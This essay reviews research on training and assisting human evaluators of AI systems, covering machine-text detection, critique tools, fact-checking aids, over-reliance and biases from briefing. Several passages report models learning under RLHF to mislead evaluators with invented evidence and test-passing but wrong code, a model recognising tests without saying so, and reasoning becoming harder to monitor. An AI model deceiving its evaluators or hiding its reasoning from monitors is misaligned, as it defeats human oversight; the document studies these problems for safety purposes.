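This comparison is limited because nobody assigned people to use ChatGPT for a year, so the five may have been unusually attentive readers to begin with. Russell and colleagues found one person who did almost perfectly, then recruited four others with a similar background. All four did well too, so luck is an unlikely explanation, but the result doesn't show whether talent or experience was responsible.

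The study also can't be compared directly with the one by Clark and colleagues. Their readers saw passages of little more than 100 words from a model that OpenAI had not yet trained to behave like a chatbot, and modern chatbots may have a more recognisable style.

Russell and colleagues tested whether the experienced readers' knowledge could be written down. They compiled the readers' explanations into a guidebook and gave it to AI models doing the same task. When GPT-4o answered without reasoning first, the guidebook raised the share of machine-written articles it caught from 71% to 76%. Another model, o1, did worse with the guidebook in the same setting. People might use such a guidebook better than a model does, but nobody tested this by giving it to the four inexperienced readers.

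### Lessons drawn from a model's own behaviour

Clark and colleagues chose the clues in their lessons themselves, whereas Lai, Liu and Tan (2020), in *"Why is 'Chicago' Deceptive?"*, drew them from a model. Their tutorials taught people to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones, using advice from research papers or examples, with explanations, that an algorithm had picked from the model's training data. People judged reviews better after the tutorials, whether or not the model also helped them during the task. Tutorials based on simple models were more useful than those based on a deep-learning model, although the deep-learning model was better at the task.

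Those tutorials taught people what the model had learned, but evaluators may also need to learn where a model goes wrong. In *Teaching Humans When to Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2022) chose practice questions that represented an AI's strengths and weaknesses. People answered them with the AI's help and tried to write their own rules for when to rely on it. Not everyone drew the right lessons from the examples, but those who did performed better afterwards.

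Mozannar and colleagues therefore supplied the rules in a follow-up, *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023). An algorithm looked for groups of similar cases in which people relied on the AI too much or too little, and a language model described each group. Teaching people these descriptions could make their joint decisions with the AI more accurate. Neither study used people's judgements to train a model, but knowing that an AI often misses traffic lights at night, for example, should help an evaluator decide what to check.

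#### From one success to the next task

Without such lessons, people have to work out a model's weaknesses from whatever they happen to see. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 19,000 examples of people doing this across 79 kinds of task. People saw whether a respondent had answered one question correctly, then judged whether that respondent would get another right.

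People who saw how a language model answered some questions inferred how it would do on others, in consistent ways that software could predict. But language models don't fail in the patterns people expect. A person who can solve a hard equation can almost certainly add up a bill, but that inference is less safe for a language model. Vafa and colleagues found that when mistakes have serious consequences, more capable models can do worse than less capable ones on the questions people choose to trust them with, because their successes elsewhere have made people overconfident.

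An evaluator who has just approved ten impressive answers may therefore check the eleventh less carefully. Because people generalise in similar ways, evaluators are likely to be less careful on the same questions. That would be the kind of shared error premise 3 requires, although this study measured people's expectations, not their ratings.

### When training teaches the model what evaluators miss

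In the examples so far, the model's faults stayed the same while people learned about them. In RLHF, evaluators' judgements change the model, so its faults can change too. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared how well people judged two small language models before and after RLHF.

Wen and colleagues selected and prepared their evaluators with some care. For questions about a long text, they hired 45 people with experience of reading and question-answering, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. Each practised on ten items, and the researchers dropped people who were too inaccurate or agreed with the model blindly, which left 35. For programming, they hired 20 people who knew Python well, had them practise on ten programs, and kept ten of the people. The practice was mainly for teaching people the interface and screening them.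 The researchers don't describe correcting people's answers, which was the part of training that helped most in the studies of job ratings.

The evaluators then judged whether an answer or program was correct, without knowing which version of the model had produced it:

| What the model learned from | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs they accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
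| Questions: a reward model built on judgements of similar answers | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions: a reward model built on general chatbot preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming: passing two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

In the first row, evaluators ended up less accurate than a coin toss. Evaluators approved the models' work 6 to 14 percentage points more often after training, although it was hardly more correct than before. Most evaluators got worse (71% in the first row and 90% in the last), so a few gullible evaluators can't explain the result. Laziness can't explain it either, because evaluators on the programming task spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests.

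#### How the models got past them

On the reading questions, the model invented evidence for wrong answers both before and after it was trained. Before training, the evidence was sometimes irrelevant, and the model might start an argument by defending one answer and end by defending the other. After training, its arguments were consistent and its invented statistics looked convincing.

Evaluators had been able to catch wrong programs by looking for lines likely to crash on unusual inputs and by trying a few simple tests. The trained model wrote fewer of those risky lines. Its programs were also harder to read, so evaluators relied even more on their tests, and some wrong programs passed all of them. One program passed all of the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full set.

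A lesson on the original model's typical errors would have taught evaluators to look for the faults that training was about to remove. Training rewards whatever looks right to evaluators, so the errors that remain are increasingly the ones people don't notice.

#### How far the result reaches

Evaluators had three minutes for a reading question, but the text was about 5,000 tokens long and would take most people around 15 minutes to read, so they had to rely heavily on the model's argument. With more time they would probably have caught more errors, although paid evaluators often work quickly too.

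The programming model also learned from a stand-in for people's ratings rather than from people directly. Wen and colleagues rewarded it for passing the two easiest tests available, because evaluators in a pilot had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. This reward matched people's ratings almost as well as one person's ratings matched another's (a correlation of 0.59 against 0.63).

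The experiment shows that a selection test and ten practice items aren't enough to protect evaluators. Every evaluator had gone through both, so we don't know whether people with neither would have done even worse.

Changing the reward helped more. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for outputs that were actually correct, the models improved at the tasks, and people's acceptance of wrong outputs rose much less. This method requires knowing the correct answers, and developers who know them may not need human evaluators for that task.

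### Why trained experts still disagree

The evaluators in the study by Wen and colleagues were all looking for a correct answer, but experts who rate a chatbot's advice may look for different things. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists scored 360 replies from four chatbots to invented messages about mental health. The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes together going through the scales, rating practice examples and discussing their differences.

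The psychiatrists still agreed poorly. Jafari and colleagues measured agreement by the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the replies. It would be 1 if the psychiatrists all gave each reply the same score, and researchers usually regard anything below 0.40 as poor. It ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across the eight qualities they scored. The psychiatrists disagreed most on replies about hallucinations and suicide, and least on replies about ADHD.

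These figures may exaggerate the problem somewhat, because the measure also falls when all the replies are similar in quality. But the disagreement had a clear pattern. One psychiatrist gave 92% of replies a 2 out of 5 for being open about the chatbot's limits, and nearly always gave a 2 even when a colleague gave the same reply a 4.

#### Different standards

Interviews showed why the scores differed. The stricter psychiatrist gave a high score only if the reply explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. The colleague was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. In general, one of the three first considered possible harm, another whether the person would go on to seek help, and the third whether the reply suited the user's culture.

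Teaching these experts more about chatbots would probably not have made them agree, since they disagreed about what a chatbot ought to do. The developers could add a rule that replies must, or need not, mention that the user is talking to an AI. Frame-of-reference training would then raise agreement as usual, but nobody would have learned which psychiatrist was right. Jafari and colleagues worry that longer discussions would similarly produce ratings that measure conformity instead of independent judgement. In Coyne's terms, the experts would stop providing evidence and become an extension of the designers.

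Experts may also resist such training. Thampy and colleagues note that experienced examiners who assess doctors at work seem to change less when the official standard conflicts with their own.

#### Missing information

Some of the disagreement had a more practical cause. The psychiatrists couldn't see who had written the message, and one pointed out that two of them might imagine different people. The same reply could suit one patient and harm another. They also couldn't see what happened afterwards. One said, "There's no blood test for a good response." Describing the user might bring the ratings closer together without requiring anyone to give up their standards, but the study didn't test this.

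Jafari and colleagues suggest asking experts to state their approach before they start rating, and keeping ratings from different approaches separate instead of averaging them. They also suggest treating strong disagreement as a sign that a reply needs careful human review. The study included only three psychiatrists, all trained in the United States, so it can't show how common these approaches are. It also can't show how consistent each psychiatrist was, because nobody rated the same reply twice.

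### Facts, practice or the right people

Training that only gives evaluators facts has had the weakest results. Telling raters about common errors made them no more accurate, and sometimes less accurate. Telling people which clues reveal a machine made little difference. Facts probably help more when they identify a specific group of cases to check, as in the onboarding lessons by Mozannar and colleagues.

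Practice with correction has the best experimental support because researchers have tested it in many randomised experiments. Its effects are moderate in studies of job ratings and small in the one study of machine-written text, where people had only three practice items. It needs correct answers, so developers can use it more easily for factual errors and faulty code than for matters of taste.

Choosing the right people made by far the largest difference in any of these studies. Russell and colleagues' two groups differed in accuracy by more than 40 percentage points. But the better readers probably did better because they had spent hundreds of hours with language models, so selection may largely be a way of hiring people who have already practised. Selection also seems to depend on choosing people for the right skill. Wen and colleagues selected people for general ability on the task, but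 this ability didn't prepare them for a model that had learned to get its errors past people like them.

Developers can combine selection and training by testing candidates on outputs with known answers, then correcting the mistakes of those they keep. They would be wise to include outputs that earlier evaluators wrongly approved, because people would catch most ordinary mistakes without training.

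### How soon a lesson goes out of date

OpenAI released o1 while Russell and colleagues were still running their experiments, so they could see what happened to their experienced readers when a new kind of model appeared. The table shows the share of machine-written articles that two of the five readers caught, and the share that the majority vote caught:

| Articles written by | Reader 2 | Reader 3 | Majority of five |
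|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96.7% | 86.7% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 80.0% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4o, then paraphrased | 86.7% | 93.3% | 100% |
| o1-pro | 90.0% | 16.7% | 96.7% |
| o1-pro, disguised as human writing | 86.7% | 0% | 100% |

Reader 3 relied too much on how informal the writing was, and went from useful to almost useless between one batch of articles and the next. Reader 2 depended on a list of typical AI words and had never used Claude, which overuses different ones. On the Claude batch, Reader 2 caught fewer of the AI-written articles and mistook 30% of the human-written ones for AI. The other three readers used a wider range of clues and caught at least 90% of the AI-written articles in every batch. With o1-pro, the readers also started looking for signs of a human writer, such as repeating the plain word "says" where an AI would use synonyms.

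The majority stayed reliable because the readers didn't all lose the same clue at once. If they had all learned from a single guidebook, they might well have all been wrong together. Developers who train evaluators on a list of known faults therefore risk having them all make the same errors each time the model changes.

What evaluators learn about a model's errors can also become outdated without a new release. In the study by Wen and colleagues, one round of training the model removed many of the faults that people knew how to find. Evaluators who agree when judging one model may also disagree when judging another. In Jafari and colleagues' study, the criterion that psychiatrists disagreed on most was openness about limits for GPT-5, empathy for Grok-4, and severity of potential harm for Claude.

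None of these studies taught people one model's failures and then tested them on its successor, so it is unclear how long such lessons typically stay useful. Lessons about the task should last longer. A programmer who learns to test code with very large inputs can use that skill on any model's programs. This training would have addressed a gap in Wen and colleagues' pilot study, where evaluators avoided complicated inputs. Developers could check whether lessons about a particular model still work on each new version by mixing in outputs already known to be right or wrong and seeing whether evaluators still catch the errors.

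## Assisting evaluators with tools while they judge

Evaluators have to remember what they learned about a model's errors, and what they learned may not apply to the model's next version. A tool could avoid both problems by giving evaluators the information they need for the answer they are judging.

Suppose an evaluator is checking a chatbot's claim that a bridge opened in 1932. One tool might find evidence about the answer, such as a newspaper report of the opening. Another might write a critique, such as "the page cited here gives the year as 1934". A third might display the model's confidence that the date is right, such as 55%. The newest tools turn the model's internal activity into words, which might indicate that the date was a guess.

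These tools replace different kinds of knowledge. An evaluator who has the newspaper report doesn't need to know anything about bridges, and one who has an accurate confidence score doesn't need to know which questions the model tends to get wrong. None of the tools in the experiments below replaces knowledge of the learning rule, so they can replace only some of what a briefing might teach.

### Critiques written by a model

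OpenAI first tested critiques on summaries. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) trained a language model to imitate human-written critiques. Each summary covered one aspect of a text, such as the setting of a story, and evaluators had to list as many flaws in the summary as they could. Some also saw up to eight of the model's critiques and could adopt any of them with a click.

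With the model's critiques, evaluators found about 50% more flaws in the summaries and took only slightly longer. But they edited just 15% of the critiques they adopted, so they may have been accepting false ones. To check this, the researchers had people write misleading summaries and record the flaw they had hidden in each. Evaluators found the hidden flaw 45% of the time with the model's critiques and 27% of the time without them. The writers of the summaries judged 71% of the critiques that evaluators gave with assistance to be valid, compared with 73% of those given without it.

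The share of valid critiques hardly changed, but people wrote more critiques, so the number of false ones also rose. Valid critiques went from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary, and false ones, calculated from the percentages, went from about 0.23 to 0.39. The extra valid critiques are worth the extra false ones if someone checks each flaw before using it, but less so if evaluators simply lower their score for every flaw listed. Evaluators with critiques did rate the model's own summaries lower, at 4.9 out of 7 rather than 5.6.

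Evaluators were told to read only as much of the text as necessary, so the critiques may have partly replaced reading. That could still be useful to developers, since paid evaluators often have little time.

#### Training a critic on planted bugs

Two years later, another OpenAI team used RLHF to train CriticGPT, a model that critiques computer code (McAleese, Pokorny et al., *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024). Contractors inserted a subtle bug into code that ChatGPT had written and described the bug as if they had caught it in a review. They aimed for bugs that an existing critic would miss in at least one of three attempts. The contractors then rated several critiques of the altered code, and CriticGPT learned from these ratings.

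Because the bug was planted, the contractors already knew one thing a good critique should mention. Otherwise, they would have had to work out whether an obscure claim about a Python library was true. They agreed with each other more when they had a description of the bug, and critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse in automated tests. So the researchers had to give evaluators some of the knowledge they lacked before building a tool to help them.

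CriticGPT caught substantially more of the planted bugs than contractors did, although the contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each critique. The researchers also had contractors edit CriticGPT's critiques. The edited critiques were more complete than the ones contractors wrote alone, but no more complete than CriticGPT's. They contained fewer invented bugs and petty complaints than CriticGPT's, but more than the contractors' unaided critiques.

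McAleese and colleagues then ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that one evaluator had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer alongside the critique, and in 24% of these cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second person gave a similarly poor rating only 6% of the time. These percentages aren't directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged. There was also no answer key, so false critiques may have persuaded some of the reviewers who agreed.

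The best test would be to train one model on feedback from people who used the critic and another on feedback from people who didn't. The researchers considered this too expensive. They assumed that catching more bugs leads to a better model, but warned that critics may introduce consistent new biases into people's ratings.

### When an accurate aid makes people worse

*Over-reliance* means that people do worse with an aid than without it on the cases where the aid is wrong. An average can conceal this. Suppose evaluators have to judge 1,000 answers with an aid that is right 90% of the time. Alone they are right about 75% of the answers, but they tend to follow the aid when they have it:

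| | Answers | Judged correctly without the aid | Judged correctly with the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| The aid is right | 900 | 675 (75%) | 855 (95%) |
| The aid is wrong | 100 | 75 (75%) | 30 (30%) |
| All | 1,000 | 750 (75%) | 885 (88.5%) |

The aid cuts the number of mistakes by more than half. But on the 100 answers where the aid is wrong, people catch fewer than one in three errors with it, down from three in four without it.

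The damage is worse if developers take a majority vote. If eleven people vote independently on one of those 100 answers, each with the chance of being right shown in the table, the majority is right 97% of the time without the aid and 8% of the time with it. Voting corrects scattered errors, but the aid leads most people to make the same one. If the aid also shares the weaknesses of the model being judged, training may reward the mistakes that people no longer catch.

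People can also fail to use an aid when it is right, which researchers call under-reliance. The table shows 45 such cases, in which the aid was right but people still answered incorrectly.

### Showing the evidence without the verdict

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, is the most informative comparison of different aids. The researchers asked people to check sentences from real replies by Google's chatbot. Their AI fact-checker split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, selected word-for-word quotes, explained whether the quotes supported each claim, and gave a verdict. Because it worked in steps, the researchers could show people some parts of its output and hide others.

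Across all 1,918 sentences, the AI was right 87.7% of the time and individual people 75.1%. The main comparison used the 280 sentences on which the AI was least confident, where its accuracy was 60.5%. Ten separate groups of people judged these sentences, one without help and nine with different kinds of help.

| What people saw | Accuracy on all 280 | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
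|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and selected quotes | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

The paper gives the bottom-right figure only on a chart, but it can be worked out from the other numbers. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdicts made people more accurate when the AI was right but much less accurate when it was wrong, so their overall accuracy was not significantly higher than without assistance. Search results and quotes alone were the only kind of assistance that significantly improved overall accuracy, and they did not lower accuracy when the AI was wrong. In those cases, the quotes may have been sound, and the AI may have erred only in the conclusion it drew from them.

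Two other displays caused no over-reliance but didn't help either. One showed the search results without the selected quotes. The other was a kind of debate that showed people one complete fact-check arguing that the sentence was accurate and another arguing that it wasn't. Accuracy with the debate was 64.9%. Jain and colleagues suspect that people ignored much of the text because it was about twice as long as the next longest display.

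#### A confidence score on the screen

When the AI was wrong, people who saw its verdict and confidence score did significantly worse than unassisted people (p = .042). People who saw only the verdict also did worse, but the difference was just short of statistically significant.

This is surprising, because the AI's confidence in these sentences was at most 62%, not far above a coin toss. The researchers had told people to treat the score as the chance that the AI had reached the right verdict, and over the full set of sentences it was fairly accurate. People saw these scores and still followed the AI's mistakes.

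Confidence scores were more useful for deciding which sentences people should judge. Jain and colleagues accepted the AI's verdict whenever its confidence was above 62% and used a majority vote of unassisted people for the rest. This raised overall accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%. When the people also had the search results and quotes, accuracy rose to 91.3%. Part of the last gain may be due to practice, because people from the earlier rounds could take part again. The researchers chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences on which they measured accuracy, which probably overstates the method's accuracy slightly.

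#### When practice replaced the tool

By a later round, the same pool of people had checked many more sentences, and their unassisted accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. The search results and quotes no longer helped significantly on the low-confidence sentences. The complete display, with reasoning, verdicts and confidence, now made people significantly less accurate overall.

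One plausible reason is that people had learned to find good sources themselves, so the quotes added little. The researchers didn't randomly assign people to practise, and the better fact-checkers may have been more likely to return. Still, the result suggests that a tool and training can substitute for each other, and that developers who introduce a tool for beginners should test it again once those beginners are experienced.

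### Explanations and joint accuracy

Explanations made little difference to the corrections people gave an email sorter, but they might still help someone decide whether to accept an AI's answer. In several early studies, people with an AI that explained itself were more accurate than people alone, but Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI was usually much more accurate than the people. The explanations had moved people closer to the AI's accuracy, but the AI alone would have been more accurate still.

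They therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI performed about equally well. Participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from the American law school entrance exam. Some saw only the AI's recommendation and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation. For the reviews, this highlighted the words or phrases that supported the recommendation.

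For the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence were right 89% of the time, better than either alone. Those who also saw highlighted words as an explanation were right 88% of the time, not a significant difference (p = .24). Explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy on the other two tasks either, even when a person had written them. Each condition had about 100 participants, so a large benefit would probably have shown up.

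The averages again combined opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the answer was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, explanations made people more accurate when the AI was wrong. Most of the AI's mistakes there were easy to spot, and people learned after each review whether they had been right. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people began to rely on the AI less after seeing these mistakes.

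They also tried an explanation that changed with the AI's confidence. When the AI was unsure, the explanation also highlighted reasons for the other answer. People then agreed less often with the unsure AI, as intended, but their accuracy did not improve significantly. A person who suspects that an answer is wrong still has to find the right one.

#### The largest recent test

Later work has mostly confirmed that assistance doesn't automatically combine the strengths of people and AI. A 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues, cited by Jain and colleagues, found that people working with AI often do worse than the better of the two alone. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test on tasks related to AI safety, with 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items. Participants judged, for example, whether an agent's plan was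 unsafe or whether a model was lying.

Without assistance, a vote of three people was right 62.5% of the time and Anthropic's Sonnet model was right 65.3% of the time. But on 12.7% of all items, the people were right and the model was wrong, so someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have been right 78% of the time.

Both tools they tested lost much of this advantage. One showed three candidate answers from Sonnet, each with a short rationale. To discourage people from simply following the model, the researchers put the answers in random order and hid the model's confidence. The other tool used Google's Gemini to divide the question into parts, answer the parts it was confident about, and leave the rest to the person.

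People corrected far fewer of the models' errors when they used the tools. On items that Sonnet got wrong when working alone, people's accuracy fell from 36.7% without assistance to 20.6% with the three candidates. On items that Gemini got wrong, it fell from 36.2% to 21.8% with the divided questions. People improved by 7.3 and 11.5 percentage points, respectively, on the items that each model got right, so overall accuracy changed by only about one point with the three candidates and two points with the divided questions. People working alone recognised 89.7% of the unsafe plans in one set of detailed plans, compared with 81.2% and 84.9% with the tools.

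The list of candidates sometimes included the right answer when the model's preferred answer was wrong. In those cases, people choosing from the list picked the right answer only 11% of the time in a set of questions about lying, while choosing at random would have been right at least a third of the time. People couldn't see which answer the model preferred, so its wrong answers must have been more convincing than the correct alternative, perhaps because people were inclined to make the same mistakes. With the divided questions, the tool often left people little to do. In a set of questions about culture, it had already filled in 96% of the parts.

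Shi and colleagues didn't randomly assign people to the conditions, so some of the differences in results may come from differences between the participants. They also paired each tool with only one model, so it's impossible to say which tool was better. Neither tool could search the web, so they didn't test the kind of evidence that helped Jain and colleagues' fact-checkers.

### Putting internal activity into words

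Saunders and colleagues found signs that their models could sometimes identify a summary as poor without producing a useful critique of it. If a model contains relevant information that its critique leaves out, another tool might be able to extract it.

While a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations, which evaluators can't read. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a way to turn activations into sentences using two copies of the model being studied. One copy takes the activations and writes a description. The other tries to reconstruct the original numbers from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about what the numbers represent.

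During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions indicated that the model sometimes represented its situation as a test without mentioning this in its output. Knowing this would help an evaluator, because a model that behaves well when it recognises a test may not do so elsewhere. The researchers checked their audit findings with other methods. They also found that AI agents given the descriptions were better at investigating a deliberately misaligned model.

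Reading only what a model writes may also become less informative. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. These changes are one reason Anthropic's interpretability team has moved towards research that could improve safety within about 18 months. Anthropic already runs monitors that work by turning a model's internal activity into text, but Lindsey does not consider such tools reliable enough to be the main defence.

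No one seems to have tested yet whether these descriptions improve human ratings. The agents' success is encouraging, but an agent can compare hundreds of descriptions, while a paid evaluator might see one beside a reply and have a minute to decide. Evaluators may also rely on the descriptions too much, because they can't check a description against a list of numbers the way they can open a web page and check a quote. In this respect, a description is more like the AI verdicts that misled Jain and colleagues' fact-checkers than the quotes that helped them. Training also rewards descriptions for allowing accurate reconstruction, but doesn't directly reward them for being true or easy to understand.

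### Whether the tool needs its own briefing

Warning people about a tool's limits does not always stop them from over-relying on it. In a study by Jain and colleagues, everyone took a tutorial on fact-checking and had to answer every question in a short quiz correctly. People with an AI aid were then told that it was still learning, could make mistakes and should be read critically, and a similar warning appeared above its output on every item. Even so, those who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts did much worse than unassisted people on items where the verdict was wrong.

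In a further experiment, the researchers offered people a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they got at least 80% of their ratings right. The bonus did not reduce over-reliance either, so the problem probably isn't just a lack of effort.

The other experiments also gave people some instruction. Bansal and colleagues explained what the AI's recommendation, confidence and highlighting meant, and told people after every item whether they were right. Shi and colleagues explained to one group how their tool divided questions into parts, and that group also corrected fewer of the model's errors. None of the three studies had a group that used the same aid without the instruction, so the instruction may have reduced over-reliance, but it didn't prevent it.

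These warnings that the tool could be wrong applied equally to every item, so they gave people no reason to doubt one verdict more than another. Someone who heeded them might check everything, which defeats the purpose of the tool, or trust every verdict slightly less, which reduces accuracy when the tool is right.

More specific instruction has worked better. Mozannar and colleagues' lessons on when to rely on an AI helped, as did Adebayo and colleagues' warning about irrelevant signals when people also had concept scores. Jain and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Pinski and colleagues as evidence that people and AI together are more likely to outperform either alone if training covers the strengths and weaknesses of both. To give such training, developers need to know where the tool fails.

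Shi and colleagues suggest asking evaluators for their own judgement before showing them any advice from the tool, which has reduced over-reliance in other research on decisions made with AI. This may require less teaching, because evaluators would not have to understand the tool. Developers would also have a record of what people thought before the advice could influence them, and could go back to those answers if people often changed a right answer to a wrong one after seeing the advice.

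## Biases that briefing creates

Telling people that an AI fact-checker could be wrong did not stop them from following its mistakes. Other lessons made people's judgements worse, as when rater-error training made ratings less accurate. Premise 5 of the argument for teaching evaluators is that such harm is small enough that teaching removes more error than it adds.

A briefing can bias evaluators' feedback in at least four ways. Evaluators may answer differently because they know that an AI will learn from their answers. They may adopt the developers' opinion of the AI along with the facts about it, or copy accidental features of the examples in their instructions. Evaluators who understand the learning rule may also give answers meant to steer the system, which then learns from those answers as if they were sincere.

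### Knowing that an AI will learn from the answer

The shortest briefing is to tell evaluators only that their answers will train an AI. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, tested its effect with the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If it is rejected, neither gets anything. People often reject offers they find unfair, even though they would earn more by accepting any offer above zero.

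In the first experiment, 213 people responded to 24 offers of between $1 and $6 out of $10. Half came from an AI and half from other people. The researchers told 110 participants that their choices would train an AI they would face in a later session, and showed them a webcam icon in every round as a reminder. This group rejected more low offers ($3 or less) than the 103 people who heard nothing about training (p = .01). The groups didn't differ on higher offers.

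These people may have rejected unfair offers to get better offers for themselves later. The second experiment therefore added a group whose AI would face only other people. This group rejected unfair offers about as often as people who expected to face the AI themselves, and both groups rejected significantly more than the control group.

Acting fairly cost participants little in this game. They received 5% of their earnings from one randomly chosen round, so rejecting $3 cost them 15 cents, and only if the computer picked that round. Treiman and colleagues point out that people might be less principled with more money at stake.

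Even so, the effect wasn't small. Calculated from the test statistics, the difference between the groups on unfair offers was about 0.36 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.6 to 0.7 in the second. The larger review of frame-of-reference training put the training's effect on accuracy at 0.50. The two measures aren't really comparable, but a sentence and a webcam icon seem to shift people's answers about as much as a good training course.

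#### The shift outlasts the training

*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) extended this work to five experiments. Each had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to WashU Arts & Sciences' *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. People again rejected more unfair offers when they were training an AI, whether or not they could benefit from it. Government Technology's *As We Train AI, Researchers Find It May Be Training Us* reports that they did so even without the webcam icon. A feeling of being watched therefore probably doesn't explain the whole effect.

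When the participants played again two or three days later, the researchers told them that their choices would not train an AI. Those who had trained one in the first session still rejected more unfair offers, although that session had taken only about five minutes. Treiman and colleagues conclude that the behaviour had become a habit. So developers can't withdraw a briefing and then treat the evaluators as if they had never heard it.

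#### People who read the notice

Ordinary users usually learn about AI training from a consent notice, which they may not read. In *Opting In?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2026), people could decide whether to let their choices in a game train an AI and whether to read about how the training would work. Most agreed to the training without reading, and they played like people who didn't know about any training. Those who did read rejected more unfair offers. In a second experiment, a detailed notice had about the same effect as a brief one, and people spent about the same time on both.

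However, the readers chose to find out what an AI would learn from them, and they may already have cared more about fairness than people who clicked past the notice. The information may have changed the readers, or they might have rejected those offers anyway. The earlier experiments assigned people to conditions at random, so they are better evidence that the information itself has an effect.

In either case, the data come from two groups of people who behave differently, and a developer who doesn't record who read the notice can't tell the groups apart.

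#### Bias, or a view of how an AI should behave?

None of this is obviously an error. Someone may accept $2 because they could use the money and still think that an AI shouldn't make such offers. If so, their answers during training show what they want from the AI better than their ordinary behaviour would.

This would be a considered view only if people thought about what their answers will teach the AI, and the evidence mostly suggests that they don't. In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025), participants' responses to offers trained an AI that would respond to their own offers in a later session. Participants who wanted to earn as much as possible should have accepted low offers, because they would have received money immediately and taught the AI to accept low offers from them later. Across three experiments, people rejected unfair offers instead,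 and Treiman and colleagues concluded that they relied more on intuition than on calculation.

In the earlier studies, rejecting an offer could teach an AI to make better offers. Here it taught an AI to reject offers, but people reacted in much the same way. They also rejected more unfair offers when told that nobody in the study would ever face the AI, according to TRIADS, the university institute that funded the work. They kept doing so after the training had ended.

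Kool suggests that participants may not have been thinking about the future and "could just be taking the easy way out", since rejecting an unfair offer comes naturally. An intuitive answer can still express a person's values, though, and the researchers didn't ask participants about their motives.

Whether the shift is a problem depends on what the developers want to know. Treiman gives the example of people driving more carefully than usual because they are training a self-driving car. In a city where drivers often run yellow lights, a car that never does might be dangerous, so its developers need to know how people really drive. But many people presumably want a car to drive better than they do. In Coyne's terms, the careful driving is poor evidence of how people usually drive, but it may be a legitimate vote on how cars should behave.

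Paid chatbot evaluators are closer to the second case, because their job is to say how the AI should behave and many already know they are training one. Participants in the 2023 experiments weren't told how the AI would learn from their choices, and the argument for teaching evaluators is mainly about giving them that knowledge. Treiman and colleagues expect that people who knew this would also adapt to it. For example, people might punish low offers more if they knew the AI was trying to maximise its own share.

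Developers could ask evaluators to reflect before they answer, so that any shift in their judgements is at least deliberate, but this has side effects. *Label from Somewhere* (2026) describes a study in which annotators considered how their social position affected their judgements of fairness. Some became more aware of what they couldn't know and revised their judgements, while others found the task draining and put in less effort.

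### Adopting the briefer's picture of the AI

The way a briefing describes an AI may affect ratings even if the AI behaves the same way. *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues, 2020) asked people to plan a trip from Montreal with the help of a chatbot. The chatbot was actually one of five customer-service workers, who followed the same instructions for everyone and didn't know which description of the chatbot each participant had read.

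Some participants read that the bot was "modeled after" a toddler or an inexperienced teenager. Others read that it was modelled after a trained professional travel assistant or a shrewd travel executive, and a control group read no description. After excluding people who suspected that the bot was human, the researchers had 140 participants in this first study. The scores below are on a five-point scale:

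| | Toddler or teenager | Professional or executive |
|---|---|---|
| Expected usability, before the chat | 2.41 | 3.10 |
| Usability, after the chat | 4.02 | 3.58 |
| Willingness to use it again | 4.25 | 3.42 |

In a study by Khadpe and colleagues, describing a chatbot modestly lowered people's expectations but raised their ratings afterwards. The researchers attribute this to people judging an experience by how it differs from what they expected, so a chatbot described as a toddler impresses them when it can book flights. A developer who describes a chatbot modestly to stop evaluators from trusting it too much might therefore inflate its ratings.

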